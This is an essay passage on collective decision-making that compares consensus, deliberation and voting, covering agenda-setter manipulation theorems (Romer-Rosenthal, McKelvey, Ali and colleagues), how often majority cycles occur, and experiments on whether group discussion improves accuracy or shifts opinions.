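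Pete Resnick explained the idea in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, published in 2014 as RFC 7282. (At the IETF, an RFC is a numbered document, not a dispute as on Wikipedia.) Resnick argues that a lack of disagreement matters more than agreement. A chair who asks people which design they prefer will get a list of preferences. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can't live with a design, and why. If someone points out a flaw, the group has to change the design or explain why the flaw is tolerable, but it doesn't have to satisfy the person who objected.

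According to Resnick, a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if the five have raised a problem that nobody has answered. Five in favour and a hundred against may be enough if the hundred turn up late and bring only an objection that the group has already dealt with. An extra supporter without a new argument therefore changes nothing, whereas under May's conditions one more supporter can break a tie. Participants at meetings sometimes hum to show support, which gives the chair a rough impression without an exact count. Resnick treats the hum as a way to find out what still needs discussing rather than as a way to decide the question.

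RFC 7282 explains good practice but isn't a binding procedure, and a chair can misjudge which objections deserve an answer. Participants can appeal, but the appeal also depends on someone's judgement. The method is also better suited to engineering than to most politics. People who disagree about whether a protocol will lose messages can test it, but a test can't settle whether AI art is theft. In that dispute, each side may sincerely believe that the other has never answered its main point.

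Under this rule, an attacker like the one who borrowed enough votes to empty Beanstalk's treasury would gain nothing from having more votes, but could gain from submitting more arguments. It now costs almost nothing to have a language model write fifty plausible technical objections, and somebody has to read them all before the chair can call them answered.

### Who does the talking

Advocates of voting complain that discussion favours members who have time and speak well. *Can reason be democratic?* (2017) grants this, but replies that majority voting also treats people unequally, because it lets the majority impose its decision on everyone else. This is a good point about permanent minorities. A group that makes up 10% of a community will lose every vote that divides it from the rest. It might persuade other members through discussion, but only if someone in the group has the time and confidence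 to argue its case.

Philosophical ideals of deliberation don't answer this objection, because they assume the problem doesn't exist. In a passage quoted on the page for *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen writes that his own ideal procedure and Habermas's both stipulate that inequalities of power are absent. This leaves open what happens when they are present.

On most online platforms, a few people dominate the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues describe how unlimited commenting lets the most active members crowd out the others, and how accounts with many followers gain still more attention. To counter this, Polis and a newer platform, deliberation.io, limit how much each person can contribute. They also switch off direct replies, which stops quarrels between individuals. Stanford's online platform for video discussions gives people timed turns. Automatic translation and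 simpler wording can bring in members whom a fast discussion in English would exclude.

These remedies protect quieter members, but taken far enough, they turn the discussion back into a poll. If participants can't reply to one another, they can't answer objections, and answering objections is the point of the IETF's method. Tessler and colleagues raise a related doubt about Polis, where participants vote on one another's short statements and may never engage with the reasoning behind them.

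### Silence and false agreement

Both Wikipedia and the IETF treat silence as a kind of assent. Members who say nothing may agree, but they may also be absent, intimidated, tired of the subject or unaware of it. Reading their silence as consent is fairly safe when the group can easily reverse its decision, as on Wikipedia, where an editor who notices a bad change a month late can still dispute it. It is much riskier when the decision spends money or ends up in a million devices. A secret ballot after the discussion would reveal opposition that nobody wanted to voice, which is a good reason to deliberate before voting rather than instead of it.

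Full agreement also becomes very unlikely as a group grows. If each member independently has a 2% chance of firmly opposing a given proposal, a group of ten will have no opponents about 82% of the time, but a group of a hundred will have none only about 13% of the time. A large group that insists on unanimity will therefore mostly keep the default or wear opponents down until they stop objecting. Resnick regards such surrender as a failure because the problem the objector saw is still there. A group can also reach agreement by making the text so vague that it commits nobody to anything.

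Some advocates of deliberation have responded by aiming for less than full agreement. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose that a group should try to agree on what the issue is and which considerations bear on it, even if its members still want different things. Enríquez and colleagues likewise want AI systems to help people disagree constructively without pushing them towards premature consensus. A group with this aim will usually need to vote at the end.

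### Deliberation without politics

Farrell and Han argue that research on AI and democracy leans too heavily on deliberation and on *sortition*, the selection of citizens by lot. AI companies have funded such work. Farrell and Han think it appeals to engineers because it presents politics as a problem of combining the beliefs of separate individuals and promises an answer without a struggle for power. They point to France, where President Macron's citizens' assemblies were supposed to address public discontent and appear to have failed.

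In their view, people come to politics as members of groups with interests to defend, and they compromise because they expect to deal with each other again. A party that loses an election accepts the result if it has a reasonable chance of winning later. Strangers who meet on a panel for a few weekends don't expect to deal with each other again, so they lack these reasons to compromise or accept a loss.

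Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday to negotiate their differences, and nobody had asked members to set aside their interests. The coalition could easily have split, but its leaders kept it together. The following year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

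Farrell and Han also cite the kidney debate in support of their view. The participants cared intensely about the outcome, wanted different things and spent years together. One participant described the result as "some sort of sausage". But the participants also exchanged many reasons, so the case fits Habermas's picture better than Farrell and Han allow. They admit that they draw the contrast more sharply than the real differences warrant.

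Farrell and Han's criticism applies mainly to panels that meet once and dissolve. Wikipedia's regular editors and the IETF's engineers face the same opponents year after year, so anyone who wins an argument unfairly will need those opponents' cooperation in the next one. Farrell and Han want researchers to study whether AI tools strengthen or weaken these relationships. They accept that even the Habermas Machine, which was built to find common ground among people with no shared history, might help the factions of a lasting coalition see what they have in common.

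## The case that whoever chooses the options holds the power

Advocates of voting and advocates of deliberation usually start with an issue that has already reached the group. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people who win open disputes have power, but that people often use power earlier, by confining the group to "safe" issues so that a dispute never starts. They were criticizing Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a leading work of the pluralist school, which studied power by looking at who prevailed in actual decisions. Stone (2006), looking back on the article, describes it as a third way between the pluralists and the elitists, who thought a small upper group ran everything.

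Suppose the members of a forum vote on twenty questions a year and nearly always get what the majority wants, but nobody ever proposes a vote on how the forum chooses its moderators. Anyone who counted the results would conclude that the members were in charge. That conclusion is hard to disprove, because members who never raise the issue may be afraid to, may think it pointless, or may be happy with their moderators. Later theorists avoided this problem by assuming they knew what every member wanted and working out how far an agenda setter could move the group away from it.

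### One proposal, take it or leave it

The simplest case is a single vote on a single proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses an agenda setter who wants as large a budget as voters will approve, such as a school superintendent who sincerely believes in spending more on schools. Only the setter can make a proposal, so the voters must accept it or keep the default.

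Take a forum that is voting on its yearly budget. Each member has an ideal figure and prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to it. Call the median ideal *m*, the default *q* and the proposal *x*, and suppose that *q* is below *m* and *x* is above *q*. A member prefers *x* to *q* if her ideal is above the midpoint between them, (*q* + *x*)/2. The proposal therefore passes if the median member's ideal is above that midpoint, because everyone with a higher ideal votes for it too. This gives

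(*q* + *x*)/2 < *m*, or *x* < 2*m* − *q*.

If the median ideal is 50, a setter who wants to spend as much as possible can get the following:

| Default | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 100 |
| 20 | Just under 80 |
| 45 | Just under 55 |
| 50 or more | None above the default |

With a default of 20, the median member gains almost nothing from a budget of 79, which is about as far above her ideal as the default is below it. A budget of 50 is the Condorcet winner, so it would beat 79 in a direct vote, and there is no majority cycle to exploit. The forum ends up with 79 only because nobody else has the right to propose 50.

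The exact formula depends on members judging budgets by distance. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when the default is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can get and may raise it. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they may approve a new one even though every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

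This makes some popular reforms look risky. In the 1970s, members of the US Congress wanted to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might increase waste in programmes that most people wanted to keep, because the agencies could threaten people with losing those programmes entirely. An online community whose rules expire unless members renew them could have the same problem. If the only alternative were no spam rule, members might accept a much harsher one than they wanted.

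Oregon provided a test because its school districts had to ask voters to approve any spending above a legal default, and the defaults varied widely for reasons that had little to do with what current voters wanted. Each default grew by 6% a year from a base related to what the district had spent in 1916, and many were zero. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, report that the threat was strongest where the default was too low to keep the schools open. Some districts did close their schools for months after voters rejected their budgets.

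The superintendents did not use this power very well. If they had known exactly what voters would accept, nearly every proposal would have passed by a handful of votes. But in 42 of 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971, the first vote failed. Budgets passed on the second vote in 25 of these districts, on the third in 13 and on the fourth in 4. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that superintendents learned about the voters from their defeats. Many voters also seem to have overlooked state grants to their schools and so thought the default was worse than it was, which helped the superintendents.

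In 1987 Oregon introduced a "safety net", which raised the default to at least the previous year's spending. According to *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, this sharply limited the setter's ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the default. This evidence is better than a comparison between districts because the same state changed its rule. Romer and Rosenthal were testing their own theory in both cases, so an independent test would be more convincing.

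Superintendents had to guess what voters would accept. An AI system that had read every member's opinions could guess much better, and if it drafted the only proposal, it could aim closer to the limit of what members would accept.

### A forum that votes for a rule nobody wants

An agenda setter who can make several proposals in a row may get even more. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which could be a forum's possible rules for posts written with AI:

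- *z*, the default: members may post them with a label.
- *y*: members may post them only in a separate section.
- *x*: the forum bans them.
- *w*: the founder decides about each post.

The members form three blocs of equal size, and only the founder can make proposals.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1, which wants an undivided forum | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
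| Bloc 2, which dislikes AI posts | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Bloc 3, which writes with AI | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| The founder | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |

Suppose first that members vote in each round for the rule they prefer, without thinking about what comes next. The founder proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*:

1. Blocs 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *z*, so the separate section replaces labelling.
2. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, so the ban replaces the separate section.
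3. Blocs 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so the founder's discretion replaces the ban.

Every bloc prefers the original labelling rule to the founder's discretion. Everyone voted honestly, the founder counted correctly, and a majority chose the winner in each of the three votes.

Members who look ahead can prevent this if the founder has to announce the whole sequence in advance. They know that the last vote will put *w* against whichever rule is then in force, and that *w* would beat *x* but lose to *y*. A vote for *x* in the second round is therefore in effect a vote for *w*. Blocs 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *w*, so they reject *x*, and the forum keeps *y*.

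The founder can do slightly better by announcing *x* first and *y* second. If *x* passes, it will survive the vote against *y*. If *x* fails, *y* will replace *z*. The first vote is therefore a choice between *x* and *y*, and *x* wins with the support of blocs 1 and 2. No fixed sequence can get the founder *w*. In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that farsighted voters facing a fixed agenda never end up with an option that the default *covers*, meaning that the default beats the option and so does everything that beats the default. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only option that beats *z*.

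For a long time this result suggested that experienced voters had little to fear. Ali and colleagues removed the assumption that the founder must commit to a sequence. The founder now chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and everyone knows there will be three votes. Members work backwards from the last one:

| Vote | Rule in force | Founder proposes | Final rule if the proposal passes | Final rule if it fails |
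|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *y* | *w* | *x* |
| 2 | *y* | *x* | *w* | *x* |
| 3 | *x* | *w* | *w* | *x* |

If the first vote fails, *z* stays in force with two votes left. The founder would then propose *y* followed by *x*, and both would pass. Members understand this, so they treat each of the three votes as a choice between *w* and *x*. Blocs 1 and 3 prefer *w* and vote for the founder's proposal every time. They reach the same bad result as the shortsighted members did, even though they foresee it.

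Since all the members prefer *z* to *w*, they might agree to reject every offer. The agreement would break down in the last vote, because with *z* in force the founder would offer *y*, and blocs 2 and 3 would accept it. Holding out fails here because the founder can change the offer. Under the fixed sequence, the founder had to offer *w* in the last vote whatever had happened before, so members could hold out and keep *z*.

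### McKelvey's theorem

The example depends on a majority cycle in which *y* beats *z*, *x* beats *y*, *w* beats *x*, and *z* beats *w*. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such cycles are normal once a decision involves more than one issue.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara run a small forum together and must set a yearly fee in euros and a weekly limit on posts. Ana's ideal is a fee of 20 and a limit of 20. Ben wants 30 and 20, and Cara wants 20 and 30. One euro matters as much to them as one post, so they judge a package by its straight-line distance from their ideal. An agenda setter puts packages to the vote one after another:

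| Fee, limit | Distance from Ana's ideal | From Ben's | From Cara's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 22 (default) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | |
| 27, 27 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Ben and Cara |
| 27, 14 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 17.5 | Ana and Ben |
| 14, 14 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | Ana and Cara |
| 35, 35 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Ben and Cara |

After four votes, each won by two to one, the package is much further from all three members' ideals than it was at the start. To find each new package, the setter picks two members, draws a line between their ideals, and chooses a point on the other side of that line from the current package. The new package is slightly closer to those two members' ideals and much further from the third's. By repeating this with a different pair each time, the setter can move the group as far from all three ideals as the setter likes.

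Under McKelvey's theorem, often called the chaos theorem, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other if members judge packages by their distance from an ideal and no package is a Condorcet winner. With two or more issues, a Condorcet winner exists only if the members' ideals balance in a special way. Norman Schofield soon extended the result to other kinds of preferences.

William Riker drew a pessimistic conclusion from these results in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). If a different order of votes would have produced a different law, nobody can tell whether the law reflects what people want or just who arranged the votes. Riker thought voting was still useful for removing bad officials. He also thought the results explained how politicians behave. People who keep losing on the existing issues have a reason to introduce a new one that splits the majority. Riker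 called this skill *heresthetic*, the art of winning by changing the choice people face instead of persuading them.

This goes beyond the theorem, which proves only that a route exists. To follow it, the setter must know what each member wants and must keep everyone else from proposing a better package. The members must also fail to look ahead, but Ana, Ben and Cara would probably have become suspicious after the second vote.

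### When looking ahead does not help

Ali and colleagues asked when an agenda setter can get her way even if members look ahead. They call a decision *manipulable* if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. In that case, she can get her favourite from any default, given enough rounds. If the options form a finite list, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of options, or three rounds in the forum example. If the decision isn't manipulable, there is at least one default from which she can't get her favourite.

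The forum's decision is manipulable because the founder and a majority both prefer *y* to *z*, *x* to *y*, and *w* to *x*. If a majority had preferred *x* to both *w* and *z*, no change from *x* could have pleased both a majority and the founder. The founder would then have got *x*, however many votes were held. Similarly, a setter who dislikes the Condorcet winner can never get a majority to vote to leave it. With a short list of options, some sets of preferences make the decision manipulable and others don't.

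The number of issues makes a large difference when options can vary freely:

- With one issue, such as a budget, the condition fails unless the setter's ideal is the same as the median member's. Once the budget reaches 79 in the earlier example, a majority would only vote to lower it, so extra rounds gain the setter nothing.
- With two issues, it fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the members' ideals.
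- With three or more issues, it holds for almost any set of ideals. Even if the members nearly agree with one another and she wants something quite different, she can lead them to it.

When a package covers three issues, some small changes to it make almost no difference to the setter. These changes form a flat surface, and members usually prefer to move in different directions across it, so there is nearly always a direction that a majority likes. The setter can propose a small step in that direction combined with an even smaller one towards her own ideal, and both she and the majority will prefer the result to the current package. She can repeat this until she reaches her ideal.

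A setter therefore benefits from *bundling*, or putting separate issues into one proposal. If a forum's members are deciding only about AI posts and fees, the founder could add the choice of moderators to the package. This helps the founder even if they are already happy with the moderators, because it adds a third dimension to the decision. A member who asks to vote on each issue separately may look pedantic, but separate votes protect the other members from this tactic.

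Proposals that move money work even better for the setter. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara have 30 credits each and the setter has none. She proposes to take Cara's credits, then Ben's, then Ana's. In each vote, two of the three lose nothing, and a token payment would secure their support. After three votes she has all 90 credits. Ali and colleagues prove that members who foresee this still can't stop it by majority vote, and that adding such transfers makes any decision manipulable unless some member has a veto. The possibility of payment is enough, and in their model the setter ends up paying nobody.

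Supermajority requirements do little to stop the setter. If a proposal needs *k* votes out of *n*, she can take everything in *n*/(*n* − *k*) rounds, rounded up. A two-thirds requirement gives three rounds. A three-quarters requirement, such as Debian's three-to-one rule, gives four, so it delays her by only one vote.

What does restrain her is the lack of a deadline. In the forum example, the final rule depends on how many votes the members expect:

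| Number of votes | Final rule |
|---|---|
| One | *y* |
| Two | *x* |
| Three or more, with a known last vote | *w* |
| No fixed limit | *y* |

The last row comes from models in which voting continues until the founder stops making proposals or loses a vote. Members who have reached *y* won't move to *x*, because they know the founder would then ask for *w*. With a fixed last vote, the founder can make a final offer, because no proposal can follow it. Ali and colleagues point out that a setter may therefore want to invent an excuse for a deadline. In practice, a deadline can also protect members, who would otherwise have to keep defending a result against whoever has the most free time.

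These theorems are correct, but how well they apply to a community depends on whether it meets their assumptions. The most important assumption is that only one person can make proposals. Debian's developers can add options and reopen questions themselves, so the theorems mostly don't apply to Debian. They apply better to a platform whose owner writes every proposal. Ali and colleagues cite studies that found that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure. These findings fit the theory, though chairs may have influence for other reasons, such as knowing more about the subject.

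### The flying club

The best-known attempt to control a real meeting in this way took place in a flying club. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine, describes how their club chose its aircraft. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the members disagreed strongly about those. The club would decide by majority vote in a single meeting, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. The club chose the fleet that one particular member liked most. Plott's *Dimensions of Parallelism* (1986) says that the agenda was meant to produce that result, and that nobody else in the club knew this.

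No group can vote on every pair of a few hundred fleets, so someone has to turn the list into a series of questions. The choice of questions can change the result, as an invented club of 100 members shows. Forty members want a small fleet, 30 want a large one with a single type of aircraft, and 30 want a large mixed one. Everyone who wants a large fleet ranks the small one second. The small fleet would beat either large one by 70 votes to 30, so it is a Condorcet winner. But if the chair first asks whether the fleet should be small or large, and members answer according to their favourite, "large" wins by 60 to 40 and the small fleet is eliminated.

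Members who looked ahead could avoid this. If those who want a mixed fleet realise that they will lose the second vote, they should answer "small" to the first question, because that gives them their second choice instead of their last. This takes some foresight and a good idea of what everyone else wants, which is a lot to ask of ordinary members.

The agenda might not have affected the flying club's result, since Plott and Levine had not tested their theory and knew little about what the members wanted. They therefore ran experiments afterwards, using preferences based on a questionnaire club members had filled in. They paid each participant according to which option the group chose, labelled the options with letters so that nobody would think about aircraft, and told participants only their own payoffs. The experiments had fewer options than the real meeting but an agenda with the same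 mathematical structure. Plott and Levine also adjusted the preferences to make it somewhat harder for the agenda to influence the choice. When they changed the agenda and kept the preferences the same, the groups chose differently.

Plott thinks there is little doubt that agendas influence decisions in the laboratory. But to conclude that the agenda decided the real meeting, one must also assume that the club's preferences were close to those in the experiments and that its members voted in the same way. In his view, how much to trust those assumptions is a matter of judgement. According to the original article, nobody yet knew under what range of circumstances an agenda could have so much influence.

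Members may not do much to punish a chair who abuses this power. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, and gave some committees a chair who controlled the order. The chairs set the order in their own favour, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. A competent chair who does people small favours may therefore be able to exploit the agenda for a long time.

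A chair also no longer needs Plott's training. In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) study how hard it is to find a voting order that makes a chosen option win. They cover the amendment procedure, which the founder's forum used, and the *successive procedure*, in which members consider one option at a time and adopt it if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. Many parliaments use one or the other. The invented flying club would reject the small fleet under the successive procedure too, if the chair put it first. If members don't look ahead, a Condorcet winner is sure to win under this procedure only when it comes last or second to last.

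A chair who wants a particular option to win doesn't have to try all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten options. Under the amendment procedure, the work needed to find a suitable order grows roughly in line with *n* × *m*² + *m*³ for *n* voters and *m* options. With 1,000 voters and ten options, that comes to about 100,000 simple steps, which a phone can do in well under a second. The chair still needs to know how everyone would vote, and a suitable order has to exist. Bredereck and colleagues found that one very rarely did when they tried their method on real voting data.

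### How often majorities cycle

That finding supports the main reply to Riker. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had offered as majority cycles, and concluded that nearly all of them were mistaken. Riker's most famous cases came from disputes over slavery in the US before the Civil War. The politicians involved had never ranked the options on paper, so Riker had to estimate how groups of them would have done so. Mackie argued that better estimates made the cycles disappear.

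Ranked ballots leave nothing to estimate. *BallotRank* (2026) reports how often there was a Condorcet winner in three large collections:

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the US | 538 | 99.63% (all but two) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.62% |

Cycles are very rare in public elections, rarer than a standard theoretical model would suggest. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1 in 16 chance of having no Condorcet winner when a large electorate ranks three options and every possible split of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Real voters agree more than this model assumes. Many of them judge candidates along roughly the same line, for example from left to right, and if everyone did so there could be no cycle.

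The online polls are the most relevant to online communities, and more than a quarter of them had no Condorcet winner. Some of these may have had ties rather than cycles, because a poll with few voters can easily end in a tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much ties matter. It covers a varied collection that counts sports results as elections, so that each Tour de France stage, for example, is a voter that ranks the riders. Of these elections, 86% have an outright Condorcet winner, 8% have an option that loses to nothing but ties with something, and about 6% have neither. The shares vary widely by type of election. Among rankings of cities, only 37% have an outright winner, and about 35% have neither.

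Riker's defenders can reply that nobody designed the lists behind this evidence to produce a cycle, whereas a setter who wants one can look for options that create it. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara had voted on only three of their packages, 22 and 22, 27 and 27, and 35 and 35. The middle package beats both of the others, so a researcher with their ballots would record a Condorcet winner and no cycle. If the setter replaces the last package with 27 and 14, the same three people's preferences form a cycle. The researcher couldn't detect this from the original ballots, because ballots record only how voters rank the options on them.

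The reply is sound, but it doesn't restore Riker's conclusion. It shows that an agenda setter could often create a cycle if she knew members' preferences well, could invent options freely and faced no competing proposals. Mackie argued that politicians hardly ever manage this, and nobody in this dispute has produced a long list of clear cases in which they did. Some theorists also expect discussion to make cycles less likely, by bringing members to view an issue along a single dimension. An AI system that drafts options from members' stated opinions would come closer to meeting those three conditions than any nineteenth-century politician did, so the rarity of past cases is weaker evidence about communities that use one.

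Much of an agenda setter's power would survive even if cycles never happened:

| How the setter gains | Is a majority cycle necessary? | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a popular option off the list | No | Nobody else can add it |
| Making a single offer against a bad default | No | Nobody else can make a better offer |
| Splitting the options into questions, or putting the favourite first in the successive procedure | No | Members don't look ahead |
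| Leading members from one package to another, as in McKelvey's theorem | Yes | Members don't look ahead |
| Adapting each proposal to the last vote, as in Ali and colleagues' theorem | Yes, unless her favourite is already the Condorcet winner | Only she can propose, and there is a known last vote |

The first two methods require the least skill, and members can't protect against either by looking ahead. Oregon's superintendents needed only a low default and a rule that nobody else could put a budget on the ballot. They never had to find a voting cycle, and they misjudged their voters in more than a third of districts.

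## Whether discussion leads to better decisions than voting alone

If a community already has a fair list of options and only needs to choose, whether it should talk before voting depends on what its members want from the discussion. Discussion might make them right more often, change what they want, or make the losers more willing to accept the result. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a discussion can change many opinions without bringing anyone closer to the truth, and people can happily accept a wrong answer.

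### Estimates by groups of five

Some of the strongest evidence that talking improves accuracy comes from an audience of 5,180 people. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked them eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower:

1. Everyone answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question.
2. People formed groups of five, and each group had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions.
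3. Everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

The average of the whole audience's first answers had 52% less error than individual answers did. When twenty people talked for a minute in four groups, the average of the four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers, given before any discussion.

A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers. The benefit of discussion appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined at least three groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out. The jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and the groups kept some of the independence that their members lost. The average of five people's second answers, given after discussion in five different groups, was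 more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

Having a second try explains little of this. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups also did better than seven mechanical ways of combining their members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their answers.

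When people answered again privately after group discussion, the average of their answers was generally more accurate than the answers their groups had agreed on, though this varied by question. This bears on whether discussion should come before a vote or replace it, because the groups gained from talking but didn't need to reach agreement.

Answering a question about the Eiffel Tower is very different from deciding on a rule about AI-written code. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, the audience had nothing at stake and each question had a known answer. They also compared discussion with averaging rather than with a vote between options, and a community can't use averaging to choose between banning and allowing something, as it could to set a budget.

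### When everyone has read the same arguments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Across the experiments, 507 people took part online. In the main version, they chose a statement, read a short written debate between two copies of an AI model arguing opposite sides, and chose again. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator.

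| | Correct before reading | Correct after reading | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals in discussion groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Carro and colleagues correctly conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but the voting groups, which they assembled afterwards from people's separate answers, also started lower. Plain majority voting ended at almost the same level as individuals. More usefully, they found no benefit from discussion once people had read both sides, though a larger experiment might have detected a small one.

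The contrast with the audience of 5,180 is probably because Carro's participants had less private knowledge to share. The three forum moderators in the earlier example gained from talking because each knew of a drawback that the others didn't. Carro's participants had all just read the same debate, though anyone who had missed a good argument in it might still have learned something.

Accuracy depended greatly on what people read. Among those who only read a debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI expert arguing for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. In another version, people discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, too little to distinguish from chance. At least on questions of fact, a community may therefore get much of the benefit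 of a discussion without holding one, if someone writes a fair account of both sides and every voter receives it.

Discussion can also end with a group confidently agreeing on a wrong answer. In the Wason task, a logic puzzle, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because only they could break the rule, but many people choose the A and the 4.

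Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 groups of people who had discussed this puzzle. When only the exact pair of cards counted as correct, average accuracy rose in 41% of the groups and fell in 4%. That is a good record for discussion, but 24 groups ended in unanimous agreement, 13 of them on a wrong answer. A chair could not have told from the lack of objections which of these groups were right.

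### America in One Room

Many community decisions have no known right answer, so researchers look at how opinions change. In September 2019, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with 844 people who answered the same questions but received no briefing materials and joined no discussions.

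Participants talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. Before and after these sessions, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of the proposals, the two parties began far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' average ratings moved significantly closer together on 20 of these 26, while the comparison group hardly changed.

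| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

These are large shifts for one weekend. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from 65% to 34%. But the parties often came closer without moving toward each other. On refugees, both moved in the same direction, and Republicans moved further. On the economy, participants as a whole moved to the right. In the Green New Deal row, the gap widened, though by a small enough amount to be chance.

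Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials, and found little or no change among people who had only received information. In Carro's experiment, by contrast, reading produced all of the change. A plausible explanation is that a written argument can fairly easily correct a false belief about supersonic aircraft, while a view on immigration that someone shares with friends and party is harder to change unless they meet people who disagree.

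The shifts did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants had moved most of the way back to their old views, and the remaining change in their policy views disappeared in a comparison with the other group. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), their feelings about the opposing party had mostly reverted too.

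Their voting intentions, however, still differed greatly from the comparison group's. Just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, against 3.8 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, which they think the weekend prompted. The result is surprising because the policy views that might have explained it had faded, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

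Fishkin and colleagues reply that the reversion doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for advice to a government, but less so for a community that must live under the rules it adopts. If members adopt a rule after an intense discussion and drift back to their old views within a year, a majority may come to dislike a rule that it sincerely chose. Whether members see this as forgetting the arguments or getting over their influence, it is a reason to let them reopen a decision, as Debian does.

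### Groups that already agree

*Group polarisation* is the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, demonstrated it with 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They met in groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Discussion also made the members of each group more alike and widened the gap between the cities.

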